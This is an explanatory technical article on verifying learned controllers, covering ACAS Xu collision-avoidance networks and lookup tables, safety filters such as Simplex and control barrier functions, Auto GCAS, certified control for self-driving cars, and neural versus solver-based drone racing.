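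The assumptions favoured the system. The intruder flew straight at constant speed, the sensors were perfect, and the aircraft carried out every turn immediately and exactly. The program still found collisions, usually within a minute, and they also occurred with the original networks. In one collision, the intruder was approaching from behind and the aircraft was already moving clear of its path when the system ordered a turn that brought it back. In another, a 159-second encounter, the advisory changed from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the intruder's bearing jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. These bearings are the same direction but sit at opposite ends of the network's input scale.

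Random testing would probably have missed many of these cases. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million simulations under the same assumptions. The batches averaged 17 collisions when the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, but only 0.07, or about one collision per 21 million simulations, when one aircraft was climbing or descending towards the other.

They did prove safety for the rounded system when the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, after checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. That proof is of limited use because the ACAS Xu standard covers speeds only up to 600 knots, or about 1,013 feet per second. They also proved safety for fixed speeds of 200 and 185 feet per second. The program checks for collisions only once a second. If two aircraft approach head-on, each at 1,000 feet per second, the distance between them shrinks by 2,000 feet in that second, twice the width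 of the collision zone, so the proofs do not exclude a collision between checks.

The study does not establish that compression caused the collisions, because Bak and Tran did not run the same search on the table. Some of the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder that came into range too late, and even a perfect copy of the table might not have avoided those.

### The same advice in a smaller form

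Boniol and colleagues compared five of the 45 networks with the full tables, state by state:

| Network tested | Agreement where the table has "clear of conflict" | Agreement where the table has a turn |
|---|---|---|
| First | 97.76% | 57.44% |
| Second | 96.58% | 69.95% |
| Third | 92.30% | 68.53% |
| Fourth | 98.54% | 59.58% |
| Fifth | 98.22% | 59.87% |

An overall average can hide this weakness. If 95% of states needed no manoeuvre, a network that agreed on 98% of those and 58% of the rest would still agree on 96% of all states.

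These figures are much worse than the 90 to 94% that Julian and colleagues measured for turns, and compression may not be the only reason. Julian and colleagues' grid had 120 million states in all, whereas the five tables here have about 449 million, so the networks probably learned from a different version of the logic. Boniol and colleagues also do not say whether they tested each network only on the altitude situations it was trained for. In addition, a disagreement is not necessarily dangerous, since a strong left turn in place of a weak one counts as an error.

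The alternative, a binary decision diagram, reproduces the tables exactly. It is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions in which identical parts are merged. The program numbers the values of each quantity and writes the numbers in binary, so 30 bits describe a state. A complete tree of questions about 30 bits would have about a billion end points. But the same advisory covers large regions of neighbouring states, so many branches are identical, and the diagram stores identical branches only once. A path through the diagram ends as soon as the answers settle the advisory.

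The way the bits encode the numbers affects how much can be merged. Suppose there are eight distances, numbered 0 to 7, and the advice is to turn at distances 3 and 4. In ordinary binary these are 011 and 100, which differ in every bit, so the diagram has to test all three bits. The researchers used Gray code, in which neighbouring numbers differ in only one bit. In Gray code, 3 is 010 and 4 is 110, and no other number in the range ends in 10, so testing the last two bits is enough. The order in which the bits are tested also affects the diagram's size. For the table that applies after a strong right turn, automatic reordering reduced the diagram from 902,180 nodes to 483,638.

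Boniol and colleagues converted the diagrams into about 1.5 million lines of C code and compared the code's output with every entry in the tables. They then measured memory use and speed. The times are for 10 million random states, and the BeagleBone Green is a small embedded computer:

| | Lookup table | Networks | Diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory for each previous advisory | 944 MB | 0.5 MB | 1.8 to 2.8 MB |
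| Average time on a desktop | 123 µs | 1.6 µs | 0.45 µs |
| Slowest on a desktop | 7,964 µs | 3,010 µs | 2,640 µs |
| Average time on a BeagleBone Green | Did not fit | 514 µs | 7.4 µs |
| Slowest on a BeagleBone Green | Did not fit | 16,358 µs | 5,786 µs |

Part of the memory saving comes from dropping the scores. The researchers estimate that a table of only the advisories would need about 94 megabytes, which is smaller by a factor of 10, and the diagram reduces this by a further factor of at least 34. The times are measurements, not proven limits. The slowest times on ordinary computers probably include interruptions by other programs, since no path through a diagram can test the same bit twice. On a programmable chip with no operating system, every answer took between 1.2 and 2.2 microseconds. For a single intruder, all these times are far below the one-second deadline.

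The scores are needed when there are two or more intruders. Suppose the scores for the first intruder are 3 for left, 1 for right and 90 for straight ahead, and those for the second are 2, 60 and 1. The best advisory is right for the first intruder alone and straight ahead for the second alone. Adding the scores gives 5 for left, 61 for right and 91 for straight ahead, so left has the lowest total and is the best choice, although it is not the best advisory for either intruder alone. A diagram that stores only "right" for one intruder and "straight" for the other does not contain enough information to find this choice. Boniol and colleagues acknowledge that their diagrams handle only one intruder, and estimate that storing the lowest score would take about 15 more bits and make the diagrams much larger. The scores are also needed to handle uncertain measurements. Julian and colleagues' system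 averages the scores over several possible positions of the intruder, weighted by the probability of each.

### When the table fails the properties

The diagrams make it easy to check a property of the complete logic. A program builds a second diagram for the states that the property covers and intersects it with the states where the advice is wrong. If the intersection is empty, the property holds in every state. Otherwise, each state in the intersection is a counterexample. Boniol and colleagues used this method to show that the logic always advises "clear of conflict" when a slower intruder comes from behind and is at least 8,500 feet away. The condition "slower" compares two inputs, which is awkward for verifiers that treat each input as a separate range.

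They also tested the ten properties from the Reluplex study, and the tables themselves violated four. All five tables satisfy the two properties about intruders straight ahead. But when the previous advisory was a weak or strong right turn, the tables violate the rule that requires a strong right turn if a nearby intruder is approaching from the left.

Boniol and colleagues see a conflict between proofs about the networks and the behaviour of the tables the networks imitate, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Katz and colleagues had checked the strong-right rule on only one network, so the failures may involve previous advisories that Katz and colleagues never tested. Two of the other violated properties concern scores, which the diagrams do not contain, and Boniol and colleagues do not explain how they restated them. Still, the counterexamples are real entries in the reference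 tables. Either those entries are bad advice or the properties, which engineers wrote to express common sense, are wrong for some situations, and checking a copy against the tables cannot show which.

### A network with a list of its errors

The tables can also correct a network. In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, Damour, de Grancey and colleagues (2021) explored a hybrid that keeps a small table for the regions where the network may be wrong. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) at the German Aerospace Center built the first open-source version, described in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*. After training, a program runs the network on every state in the original table and stores the correct advisory wherever the network is wrong. In flight, the system checks these stored corrections first and uses the network only if the state is not among them.

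Christensen and colleagues applied the method to two simplified open-source systems, one for turns and one for climbs and descents:

| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| States | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| States the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the error table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

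Christensen and colleagues compare these totals with the 4 GiB that a full ACAS X table would need, but the simplified tables are much smaller. The hybrids store only advisories, not scores. A plain list of advisories with one byte per state would take about 2.1 MiB for turns and 35 MiB for climbs and descents, so in these examples the hybrid is larger than an uncompressed table of the same advice. This is mainly because of the error table's format, which uses about 280 bytes per entry for the vertical system. They estimate that a compact format would reduce that hybrid to about 20 MiB. They also caution that a grid for the full turn system would have about 1.2 billion states per network, and that the sizes are not a forecast for a certified product.

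The hybrid is exact only at the grid points. For turns, the grid has distances of 40,000, 48,000 and 56,000 feet, and bearings 9 degrees apart. The system rounds an intruder's distance of 43,900 feet to 40,000, and 44,100 feet to 48,000. At 40,000 feet, rounding the bearing can shift the intruder's assumed position sideways by more than 3,000 feet. The guarantee covers the advisory for the rounded position, but not whether that advisory suits the true position. Damour and colleagues' version used verification software to prove agreement over continuous regions between grid points, but only for fixed speeds and for aircraft that had already lost vertical separation.

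Christensen and colleagues argue that the hybrid meets several objectives of EASA's learning assurance. Objective LM-04 requires a generalisation bound, and they offer a bound of zero errors because every state in the grid has been tested. LM-10 and IMP-11 require developers to verify the trained network and the installed version against its requirements, and checking every state does this if the table is the requirement. EASA's 2026 draft splits LM-04 into a bound derived before testing and one confirmed afterwards, and the hybrid satisfies only the second. This is the researchers' interpretation, not a ruling by EASA. For IMP-11, engineers would also need to repeat the check on the aircraft's computer, where the network's outputs may differ slightly.

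The argument works because the network doesn't have to generalise. It only compresses known answers, so a very inaccurate network would be just as safe but would need a longer list of errors.

### Proving that the advice avoids collisions

A neural network that reproduced the table exactly would have all the table's faults. Dynamic programming minimizes the expected cost for the modelled probabilities, the chosen costs and the grid, but a low expected cost still allows some collisions. Ruling them out requires a proof that the advice keeps real, continuously moving aircraft apart.

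*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) explains why nobody verifies ACAS X by checking its table directly. The table's core has 29,212,664 regions between grid points, so a direct check would involve at least half a trillion cases. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) works out the situations in which each climb or descent advisory is safe, without using the table.

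For example, suppose two aircraft approach head-on in level flight at the same altitude, and one is advised to climb at 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second) or more. The model assumes that the pilot takes five seconds to react and that the aircraft then accelerates upward at a quarter of gravity or more. At the minimum acceleration, the aircraft reaches 25 feet per second after another 3.1 seconds, having gained 39 feet, and needs 2.4 seconds more to gain 100 feet in all. The intruder must still be more than 500 feet away at that point, 10.6 seconds after the advisory. If the aircraft close at 1,000 feet per second, the advisory is safe only if they are at least about 11,100 feet apart when it is issued.

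Jeannin and colleagues turned such calculations into general formulas and proved a theorem about them with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine decisions with continuous motion. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) gives its form:

(init ∧ L) → [((advisory; ?L ∪ skip); acc; motion)*] nocol

L is the condition that the current advisory is safe. If L is true at the start of an encounter and for every new advisory the system issues, no collision occurs, however often the cycle of advising, accelerating and flying repeats. Engineers can then test the table's advisories against L. Jeannin and colleagues tested a version of the real system this way in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015) and found advisories that failed. Those advisories would not necessarily lead to a collision, because L in its simplest form requires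 an advisory to stay safe forever without a correction, and a later advisory might still separate the aircraft.

*Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) reports that the proof took hundreds of hours of human work, and presents a method for deriving the safe regions automatically. The proof also assumed that the intruder flies in a straight line. Cleaveland and colleagues removed this assumption by treating the encounter as a game between two pilots who decide independently. They proved that, under stated conditions, one pilot always has a manoeuvre that avoids a collision, whatever the intruder does within a fixed limit on its vertical acceleration. The limit is necessary because no strategy can guarantee escape from a more agile aircraft. The theorem does not establish whether the table recommends a manoeuvre that avoids the collision.

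These proofs cover climbs and descents. For ACAS Xu's turns, engineers could run Bak and Tran's backward search on the exact tables or diagrams, since the search needs only the advisory for each rounded state. This would show which of the collisions come from the compression and which were already in the table.

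## Safety filters around a learned controller

Engineers can also keep a learned policy as the controller and add a safety filter, which passes safe commands through and changes unsafe ones only as much as needed to make them safe. The safety argument then requires a proof about the filter but not about the policy, much as the checker for braking answers worked regardless of which program produced them. Unlike that checker, the filter must always replace an unsafe command with a safe one, not just reject it. Researchers call the general approach run-time assurance, and some apply it to software agents as well as vehicles.

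### Switching to a backup controller

The older design, known as the Simplex architecture, runs two controllers side by side. As Chow, Richmond and colleagues explain in *Certified Control*, one is designed for performance and may contain a neural network, while the other, the backup, uses conservative, well-understood methods. A monitor decides which controller's commands reach the motors. It switches to the backup before the system leaves the recovery region, the set of states from which the backup can always keep the system safe.

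For the car from the first section, the backup could be full braking at 8 metres per second squared. At 20 metres per second, the car needs 25 metres to stop. If the monitor runs ten times a second and the learned policy holds its speed, the car covers 2 metres between checks. The monitor therefore has to take over once the car is less than 27 metres from the wall. At 26 metres the car could still stop, but by the next check it would be 24 metres away and unable to stop in time.

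The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement without any learned component. Its complex main controller runs alongside a simpler one based on the control laws of the older 747.

The recovery region is often hard to write down. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap et al., 2022) describes an alternative in which the monitor simulates what would happen if the backup took over after the next command. For a pendulum that has to stay upright, the monitor simulates up to 100 steps and switches to the backup if any of them is unsafe. This needs no formula for the region, but it takes more computing time at every control step.

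### Control barrier functions

A Simplex monitor replaces the whole command, even if a small change would be enough. Newer filters make the smallest sufficient change, using a control barrier function. This is a function h that gives every state a number, zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. For h to be valid, every safe state must have at least one available command that keeps

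rate of change of h ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. (The general definition allows other increasing functions of h.) Far inside the safe set, h may fall quickly. At the edge h is zero, so it may not fall at all, and a system that starts in the safe set stays there.

Suppose a vehicle is at position 8 on a track, a wall stands at position 10, and the policy sets the speed u directly. Let h be the remaining distance, 10 − x, and let α be 1 per second. The remaining distance shrinks at rate u, so the condition becomes u ≤ 10 − x. In other words, the speed in metres per second may not exceed the remaining distance in metres. If the policy requests a speed of 5, the filter solves

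minimize (u − 5)², subject to u ≤ 2,

and sends 2. It would have passed on a request for 1 unchanged. If the policy keeps requesting 5, the vehicle is 0.74 metres from the wall after one second and 0.10 metres after three, and it never arrives.

A vehicle may have several motors and several barriers. If its equations of motion are linear in the command, as they are for many vehicles, each barrier adds one linear constraint on it. The problem is then a convex quadratic program, which solvers such as EIQP can solve in a known number of iterations.

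### Where the guarantee can fail

The proof assumes the filter acts continuously. If it updated only every 1.5 seconds, the vehicle would cover 3 metres at its permitted speed of 2 metres per second and hit the wall before the next correction.

Like the braking proofs, the filter needs correct equations of motion and a correct state estimate. If the sensor reads 8 when the vehicle is at 9, the filter still permits a speed of 1 at impact.

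Actuator limits can make the filter's optimization program infeasible even when a safe command exists. A real car can change its speed only by accelerating or braking. Suppose an engineer keeps the rule that speed may not exceed the remaining distance, and the car is 12 metres from the wall at 12 metres per second. To keep obeying the rule, it must decelerate at 12 metres per second squared, but its brakes deliver at most 8. No command satisfies both limits, so the program is infeasible, even though full braking would stop the car in 9 metres, 3 metres short of the wall.

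The problem is that the barrier is not valid for this car. A better choice is the remaining distance minus the stopping distance, d − v²/16. Full braking always satisfies the condition for this barrier, so the program always has a solution, and the safe set is the same as the recovery region in the Simplex example. This barrier follows from school physics, but for a robot with many joints, or for several constraints that may conflict, nobody may know a valid one. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Walter, Markgraf and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason to compute the reachable states instead.

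Many engineers add slack variables, which turn constraints into heavy penalties, so the solver always returns a command but may break a limit.

### Inspecting a spacecraft

*Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection* (Dunlap, Bennett and colleagues, 2024) uses slack in this way. In its simulation, a 12 kg spacecraft flies around another and points a sensor at it until it has inspected nearly all of 100 points. The filter enforces nine kinds of constraint, including distance, speed, temperature, battery charge and not pointing the sensor at the Sun. Only the minimum distance between the spacecraft has no slack. The learned policy chooses a command every ten seconds, which is too slow for the filter's proof to hold, so the filter corrects the command every second.

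The researchers trained ten policies with the filter and ten without, and tested each on the same 100 starting situations:

| | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Time steps that broke any constraint | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| Time steps that broke the minimum distance | 0.14% | 0 |
| Time to finish | 3,031 s | 3,264 s |
| Total change in speed, a measure of fuel | 10.9 m/s | 15.9 m/s |

The filter prevented violations of the one constraint without slack and most violations of the others. It also caused a few violations of the speed limit along a single axis, which the unfiltered policies never exceeded. Dunlap and colleagues attribute this to conflicts between constraints.

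The 46% increase in fuel is harder to interpret because each policy flew the test in the configuration it trained in. The comparison therefore doesn't separate extra fuel due to the filter's corrections from extra fuel due to behavior the policy learned during training.

### What a conservative filter costs

Some loss of performance comes from the choice of barrier. Under the rule that speed may not exceed distance, a vehicle 2 metres from the wall takes 4.6 seconds to get within 2 centimetres of it. A car limited only by its brakes could be travelling at 5.7 metres per second at the same point and still stop at the wall, 0.7 seconds later. Raising α from 1 to 3 would raise the speed limit there to 6, so the request for a speed of 5 would pass unchanged. But a vehicle following this limit would have to brake much harder, at 18 metres per second squared from that point, which few vehicles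 can do.

The other losses depend on how the policy was trained. If engineers add the filter only at deployment, the policy may rely on actions that the filter blocks. Walter and colleagues warn that the policy can then perform poorly or fail, because it never learned a safe alternative. For example, a delivery robot that learned to cut across a forbidden area might drive up to the edge and stay there, because the filter keeps it out and it never learned a way around.

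Training with the filter in place avoids this but can make the policy dependent on the filter. Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 policies on a pendulum and two versions of spacecraft docking, then tested them with the filter on and off. In one set of two-dimensional docking runs with a Simplex filter, policies succeeded 92% of the time with the filter and 34% without it. When the researchers penalized the policy each time the filter stepped in, it succeeded 73% of the time with the filter and 46% without it. In three-dimensional docking, policies trained with the penalty did about as well with the filter (89%) as without it (92%). The pendulum policies showed no dependence. Whether a policy became dependent was partly due to the random numbers used in training.

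One likely cause of this dependence is how training assigns credit. If the policy requests 5, the filter changes it to 2 and the result is good, training rewards the request for 5 and so does not discourage it. For policies that had to work without a filter, the most reliable method was to train without one and penalize safety violations. This is an option only in simulation, where a crash does no harm. Dependence matters less if the filter will always be active in deployment, but the policy is a poor fallback if the filter fails.

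The type of filter also affected learning. Simplex filters with an explicit safe set gave the best results. The researchers attribute this to the filters intervening only at the last moment, which lets the policy explore more.

Walter and colleagues studied a related difficulty in a kind of training that computes how the reward would change if each command changed slightly. If a filter caps commands at 2, requests for 3, 5 and 50 all become 2, so a small change to any of them has no effect and the policy learns nothing from it. Some filters instead rescale the whole range of requests. If requests run from 0 to 10 and safe commands from 0 to 2, a request for 5 becomes 1. This preserves the learning signal but alters commands that were already safe. Training with modified versions of both types of filter matched or outperformed unfiltered training on three simulated tasks.

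### Ground-collision avoidance on fighter aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), in military service since 2014, is a filter of this general kind, although it overrides a human pilot rather than a learned controller. It came out of nearly three decades of research by Lockheed Martin, the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. It uses GPS and a digital terrain map to compare the aircraft's projected path with the ground, and pulls the aircraft up at the last instant. This is closer to Simplex than to a barrier filter, with the pilot as the main controller and the pull-up as the backup.

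The US Air Force first fitted the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to F-16s, and the F-35 followed in 2019. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. One rescued pilot was a trainee from an allied country who had lost consciousness under high acceleration, as Thuloweit reports in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*. The laboratory also says that 75% of F-16 fatalities result from flying into the ground and that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes.

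The 98% is the developer's own figure, and a count of rescues leaves out any needless activations. Still, a dozen pilots are alive because the system took control, and no other system in this section has a comparable record. That success may not carry over fully to learned policies. Pilots rarely put an aircraft on course to hit the ground, so the system rarely has to act, whereas a policy that has become dependent on its filter may propose actions that need correcting at every step.

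The late pull-up is deliberate. Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the Air Force's fighters, requires the system to activate only when it has to. Fighter pilots train close to the ground, and a filter with a wide margin would interrupt them constantly.

The system's sister project shows how much collision avoidance depends on the state estimate. Terrain can be mapped in advance, but avoiding another aircraft requires knowing its current position. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology*, engineers successfully flight-tested a combined system for ground and mid-air collisions in 2017 but could not field it because the aircraft lacked a suitable encrypted data link fast enough to share their positions.

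A safety filter that gets an aircraft's position from its navigation unit loses that information when the unit fails. *F-16 Navigation System Failure in Bad Weather Led to Crash off Korea* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2024) describes an F-16 that crashed off South Korea in bad weather in December 2023 after its combined GPS and inertial navigation unit and the backup both failed.

### When the barrier is itself a neural network

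Because valid barriers are hard to find, some researchers train a neural network to act as one. Nath, Yin and Chou (2025), in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, tested such a barrier on a simulated wheeled robot that had to follow a planned path, and only 46.4% of 1,000 runs stayed safe. They explain that a barrier must satisfy its condition at every state, but training typically enforces it only at sampled states. They tested one barrier on one vehicle model and were proposing an alternative, so the percentage is weak evidence about learned barriers in general. Still, the result shows that adding a filter with an unproved barrier after a policy may just add a second unverified network.

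Verification software can check a learned barrier after training if the network is small. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) reports results for a simulated satellite rendezvous. A barrier with two layers of eight neurons took 50 seconds to verify. One with eight layers of 16 was still unresolved after two hours, and one with 16 layers was invalid.

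One proposal is to check the barrier during operation, and only in the region the satellite could reach in the next few seconds. This took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, well within the 100-millisecond control interval. For the invalid barrier, looking 4 seconds ahead raised an alarm in 5 of 323 runs, and looking 20 seconds ahead raised an alarm in 181 of them. Some of the extra alarms may be unnecessary, because the longer look-ahead covers many states the satellite would never have visited. But with a short look-ahead, the alarm may come too late for any backup to help.

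Nath and colleagues certify paths from large planners without using barriers. These planners, such as diffusion models, have millions of parameters, too many to verify. The planner proposes a path, and the researchers train a small second network, typically with two layers of eight neurons, to steer the robot along it. Once the path is fixed, only the small network and the equations of motion need verifying. For each of 100 time steps, the software computes a box that provably contains every state the robot could be in, given stated limits on its starting state and on disturbances. If no box touches an obstacle and the last one lies inside the goal, the path is certified.

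This takes about 100 seconds for the wheeled robot and 36 minutes for a drone with 12 state variables, so it has to happen in advance, and the certified paths are stored in a library. In operation, the planner proposes a new path and the robot follows the most similar one in the library.

In one drone task, 78.5% of the diffusion planner's paths were safe as proposed, and 94.4% were safe when the small network steered. Every run from the certified starting region is proven safe. With a general-purpose vision-language model as the planner, only 8 of 50 runs were safe without the certified library. Simulation is a weak substitute for the proof because it can miss rare failures. A million random runs of another drone manoeuvre produced only seven collisions.

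The guarantee covers only the modelled robot, the assumed disturbances and the known obstacles. If an obstacle moves, the software can recheck a stored set of boxes in about an eighth of a second, but there may be no certified path left. The robot also always flies the nearest old plan instead of the planner's new one, so it loses some of the planner's flexibility.

### Making the controller supply the evidence

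All the filters so far take the state as given. In a self-driving car, much of the state comes from neural networks that interpret camera images, and a filter that relies on them inherits their mistakes. Chow and colleagues considered giving the monitor its own simpler perception and concluded that this does not work. They want a monitor to be verifiable, to intervene only when necessary, and to prevent collisions across a wide range of normal conditions. In falling snow, a simple laser-scanner monitor that brakes when 10% of the readings are close will stop for snowflakes, but one that brakes only at 90% may miss a motorcycle. Software that can tell snowflakes from a motorcycle is too complex to verify.

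Certified control returns the difficult work to the main controller, which must submit a certificate with each proposed action. The certificate contains sensor readings that show the action is safe. The sensors sign their readings cryptographically, so the controller can choose which readings to include but cannot forge them.

To drive straight ahead, for example, the controller submits laser readings from across the lane. Each reading is evidence that the beam's path was clear up to the point where it was reflected. The controller leaves out readings that it takes for snowflakes, and the monitor checks that the rest cover the lane without wide gaps. If the controller mistakes a fallen branch for snow and leaves out those readings too, the monitor finds a gap and rejects the certificate. The researchers tested both cases on a one-tenth-scale car, using confetti as snow and plastic cables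 as branches, and the monitor decided correctly. The monitor had 82 lines of code, compared with 2,231 for the controller.

The permitted gap determines how wide an obstacle the monitor can miss. One setting rules out any obstacle at least 90 centimetres wide at 96 metres, the stopping distance at 70 miles per hour, so the monitor would detect a car but could miss a motorcycle. A stricter setting needs more readings and takes longer to check.

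The method is less convincing for lane markings. The certificate contains a camera image and two curves that the controller proposes as the edges of the lane. The monitor checks that the curves are parallel, the right distance apart, and in line with bright or sharp edges in the image. It caught several mistakes by openpilot, a driver-assistance program, but it also rejected a lane because the paint had faded. A streak of sunlight on a concrete barrier can look like a painted line, so the researchers added a check that laser readings along the line lie on the road surface. However, the monitor has to accept the controller's position for that surface without evidence.

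Certified control helps most when the safety claim is about something a sensor measures directly, such as empty space. It helps less when the claim depends on where a lane is, because lanes are social conventions, or on whether an object is a rock or a paper bag, because both can leave the same gap in the laser readings. Sensor readings also cannot prove that a pedestrian will stay on the kerb.

A system that lands aircraft by camera can also check its results against the known shape of the runway. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) train a network to find points such as the runway's corners in an image and to estimate its own error. They caution that the network can be confident and badly wrong on images unlike its training data. Their program therefore calculates the aircraft position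 and orientation that best fit the points, works out where the points should then appear, and flags the result if the mismatch is too large. Satellite navigation receivers use a similar test to find faulty signals.

The four corners of a runway give eight image coordinates. Solving for the aircraft's position and orientation uses six of them, which leaves only two for detecting errors. The check will usually catch a single misplaced corner. But if the network finds all four corners of an identical parallel runway, the corners are consistent with each other, so the check passes even though the aircraft is lined up with the wrong runway.

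## What learning adds over optimization: drone racing and insulin dosing

A learned policy is worth keeping behind a filter only if it can do something that a solver can't. Drone racing and insulin dosing test this fairly directly, because researchers in both fields have run solvers and neural networks on the same task with the same equipment. The racing networks learned to race, whereas the insulin network learned to copy a solver, which explains much of the difference in the results.

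### Two solvers and a network on one track

A racing drone must fly through a series of gates in order as fast as it can. Near its top speed it uses almost all its thrust, so it has little left to correct mistakes. In *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, Song, Romero and colleagues (2023) compared three controllers on a track with seven gates in a hall about 30 metres square. The hardest part of the track is the Split-S, where the drone flies through one gate, dives, and comes back through another directly below it.

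In trajectory tracking, a program spends hours before the flight computing the fastest trajectory that the equations allow, which sets where the drone should be at each moment. In the air, a model predictive controller keeps the drone as close as possible to its planned position. Contouring control needs only a route. At every step it balances progress along the route against distance from it, so it can adjust the drone's speed during the flight.

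Song and colleagues used reinforcement learning in simulation to train the neural network to fly without a set timetable or route. At each step, the reward is the distance by which the drone has moved closer to the centre of the next gate, minus a small penalty for fast rotation. Moving from 10 metres away to 9.7 adds 0.3 before the penalty, and a crash subtracts 10. Training takes minutes on an ordinary workstation.

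All three controllers relied on the same simple model of the drone. The researchers tested them in simulation from 50 random starting positions, first using that model with random changes to thrust and drag, then using a more realistic model of the propellers' aerodynamics. They also flew a real drone, using motion-capture cameras to measure its position.

| | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Neural network |
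|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model: lap time | 4.92 s | 5.03 s | 5.14 s |
| Simple model: success rate | 44% | 76% | 100% |
| Realistic model: lap time | None | 5.34 s | 5.26 s |
| Realistic model: success rate | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| Real drone: lap time | None | 5.54 s | 5.35 s |
| Real drone: success rate | 0% | 50% | 85% |

With the simple model, the solvers flew the fastest laps but often crashed. They crashed more often once the drone no longer matched their equations. The network was about 0.2 seconds a lap slower than the best solver in the easiest test, but it was far more reliable in all three tests.

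Engineers can make the solvers reliable by flying the drone more slowly. In earlier work, trajectory tracking had a 100% success rate on a real drone by planning for less thrust than the drone could deliver, but a lap took 6.12 seconds. Contouring control averaged 5.8 seconds after an expert tuned it at the track. These times are 14% and 8% longer than the network's 5.35 seconds, although the network crashed in some flights.

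### Objective or method?

Song and colleagues blame the split between planning and control. The fastest possible timetable uses all the available thrust, so a drone that falls behind cannot catch up. Suppose the timetable assumes an acceleration of 30 metres per second squared and a partly drained battery delivers 5% less. After one second the drone is 0.75 metres behind and 1.5 metres per second too slow. If the timetable turns sharply after a gate, the controller soon steers towards a point already round the corner, and flying straight there may take the drone into the gate's frame. The network's reward contains no timetable, so a late drone keeps heading for the gate.

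The researchers tested this explanation with two experiments. In one, they trained a network on the solver's objective of staying close to the timetable. The network followed the timetable less accurately than the solver did, and both failed with the realistic model, so reinforcement learning was not the better optimizer. In the other, they trained two networks with the same algorithm and without random variations of the model, rewarding one for following the timetable and the other for approaching the gates. With the realistic model, the timetable network failed and the gate network passed every gate.

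This is good evidence that a timetable is a poor objective when the model is wrong. It is weaker evidence against contouring control, because Song and colleagues did not train a network on that objective. A case described in *Race to Recovery* (2026) suggests that following a route is less of a handicap. The first network to achieve superhuman lap times in Gran Turismo, a realistic car-racing simulator, learned from a reward for progress along the track's centreline and a penalty for hitting walls. That is close to the contouring objective, except that the network optimized it directly.

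### A solver that nearly matched the network

Krinner, Romero and colleagues (2024) improved contouring control in *MPCC++* and flew it on the same track with the same type of drone. Ordinary contouring control avoids the gate frames by penalizing distance from the route more heavily near each gate. The solver weighs this penalty against the reward for progress, so it may accept a risky pass to go faster. Krinner and colleagues instead used a constraint that requires the drone to stay inside a tunnel, which is wide between gates and narrows to fit each opening. Within the tunnel, the drone can choose its line almost freely, and it takes shortcuts past the corners of the gates.

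They also added a correction to the equations of motion for aerodynamic forces that the simple model omits. This correction is a learned component, since they fitted it to flight data, but people can read it because each force is a sum of a few terms, such as speed and speed cubed. A tuning program then adjusted the solver's eight weights over 600 simulated trials, scoring each by lap time and how often the solver failed. In a sense, this solver also learned from the task, though with eight adjustable numbers compared with about 76,000 in Song and colleagues' network.

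The results on the real drone were:

| Controller | Average lap time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contouring control, tuned by the same program | 5.67 s | 59.3% |
| Tunnel, simple model | 5.41 s | 100% |
| Tunnel, corrected model | 5.38 s | 100% |
| Neural network from the 2023 study | 5.35 s | 85% |

The solver had closed most of the gap. The last three lap times are too close to tell apart, since their standard deviations range from 0.14 to 0.26 seconds. The difference in reliability is also uncertain, because the solver's figure comes from ten flights of three laps each. A controller that succeeded 85% of the time would complete all ten flights about one time in five.

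To get there, Krinner and colleagues had to compensate for delays, handle solver failures, and translate the solver's output into commands that the drone's own controller accepts. They acknowledge that reinforcement learning needs much less of this engineering. Later solvers have continued to use techniques from learning. *Improving Drone Racing Performance Through Iterative Learning MPC* (2025) uses data from earlier laps to tighten the drone's path around the gates, and the drone's lap time falls from one attempt to the next.

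### What remains of the proof at full speed

Krinner and colleagues state a theorem that their drone always stays in the tunnel, a guarantee that a network of this kind lacks. Each plan must end on a precomputed loop through the gate centres that the drone can fly indefinitely. One step later, the drone can follow the rest of the old plan and add another step along the loop. So if a permitted plan exists at the start, one exists at every later step. Engineers call this recursive feasibility.

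The condition as stated constrains only the drone's position at the end of the plan. A drone that reaches the loop at the wrong speed or angle may be unable to follow it, so the condition would also have to constrain speed and angle for the argument to be complete.

A more serious difficulty is that the controller used in the flights did not strictly enforce the tunnel limits. With a fast solver and an imperfect model, strict limits sometimes left it without a solution, so the researchers replaced them with a penalty of ln(1 + e^(−100h)), where h is the distance inside the tunnel wall. If h is in metres, the penalty is 0.007 at 5 centimetres inside the wall and 5.0 at 5 centimetres outside. The solver also ran only one iteration before each command, without waiting to converge. Krinner and colleagues say that softening the limits made no practical difference to safety, and ten flights without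 a crash are consistent with this. But the evidence for this controller then comes from testing, as it does for the network.

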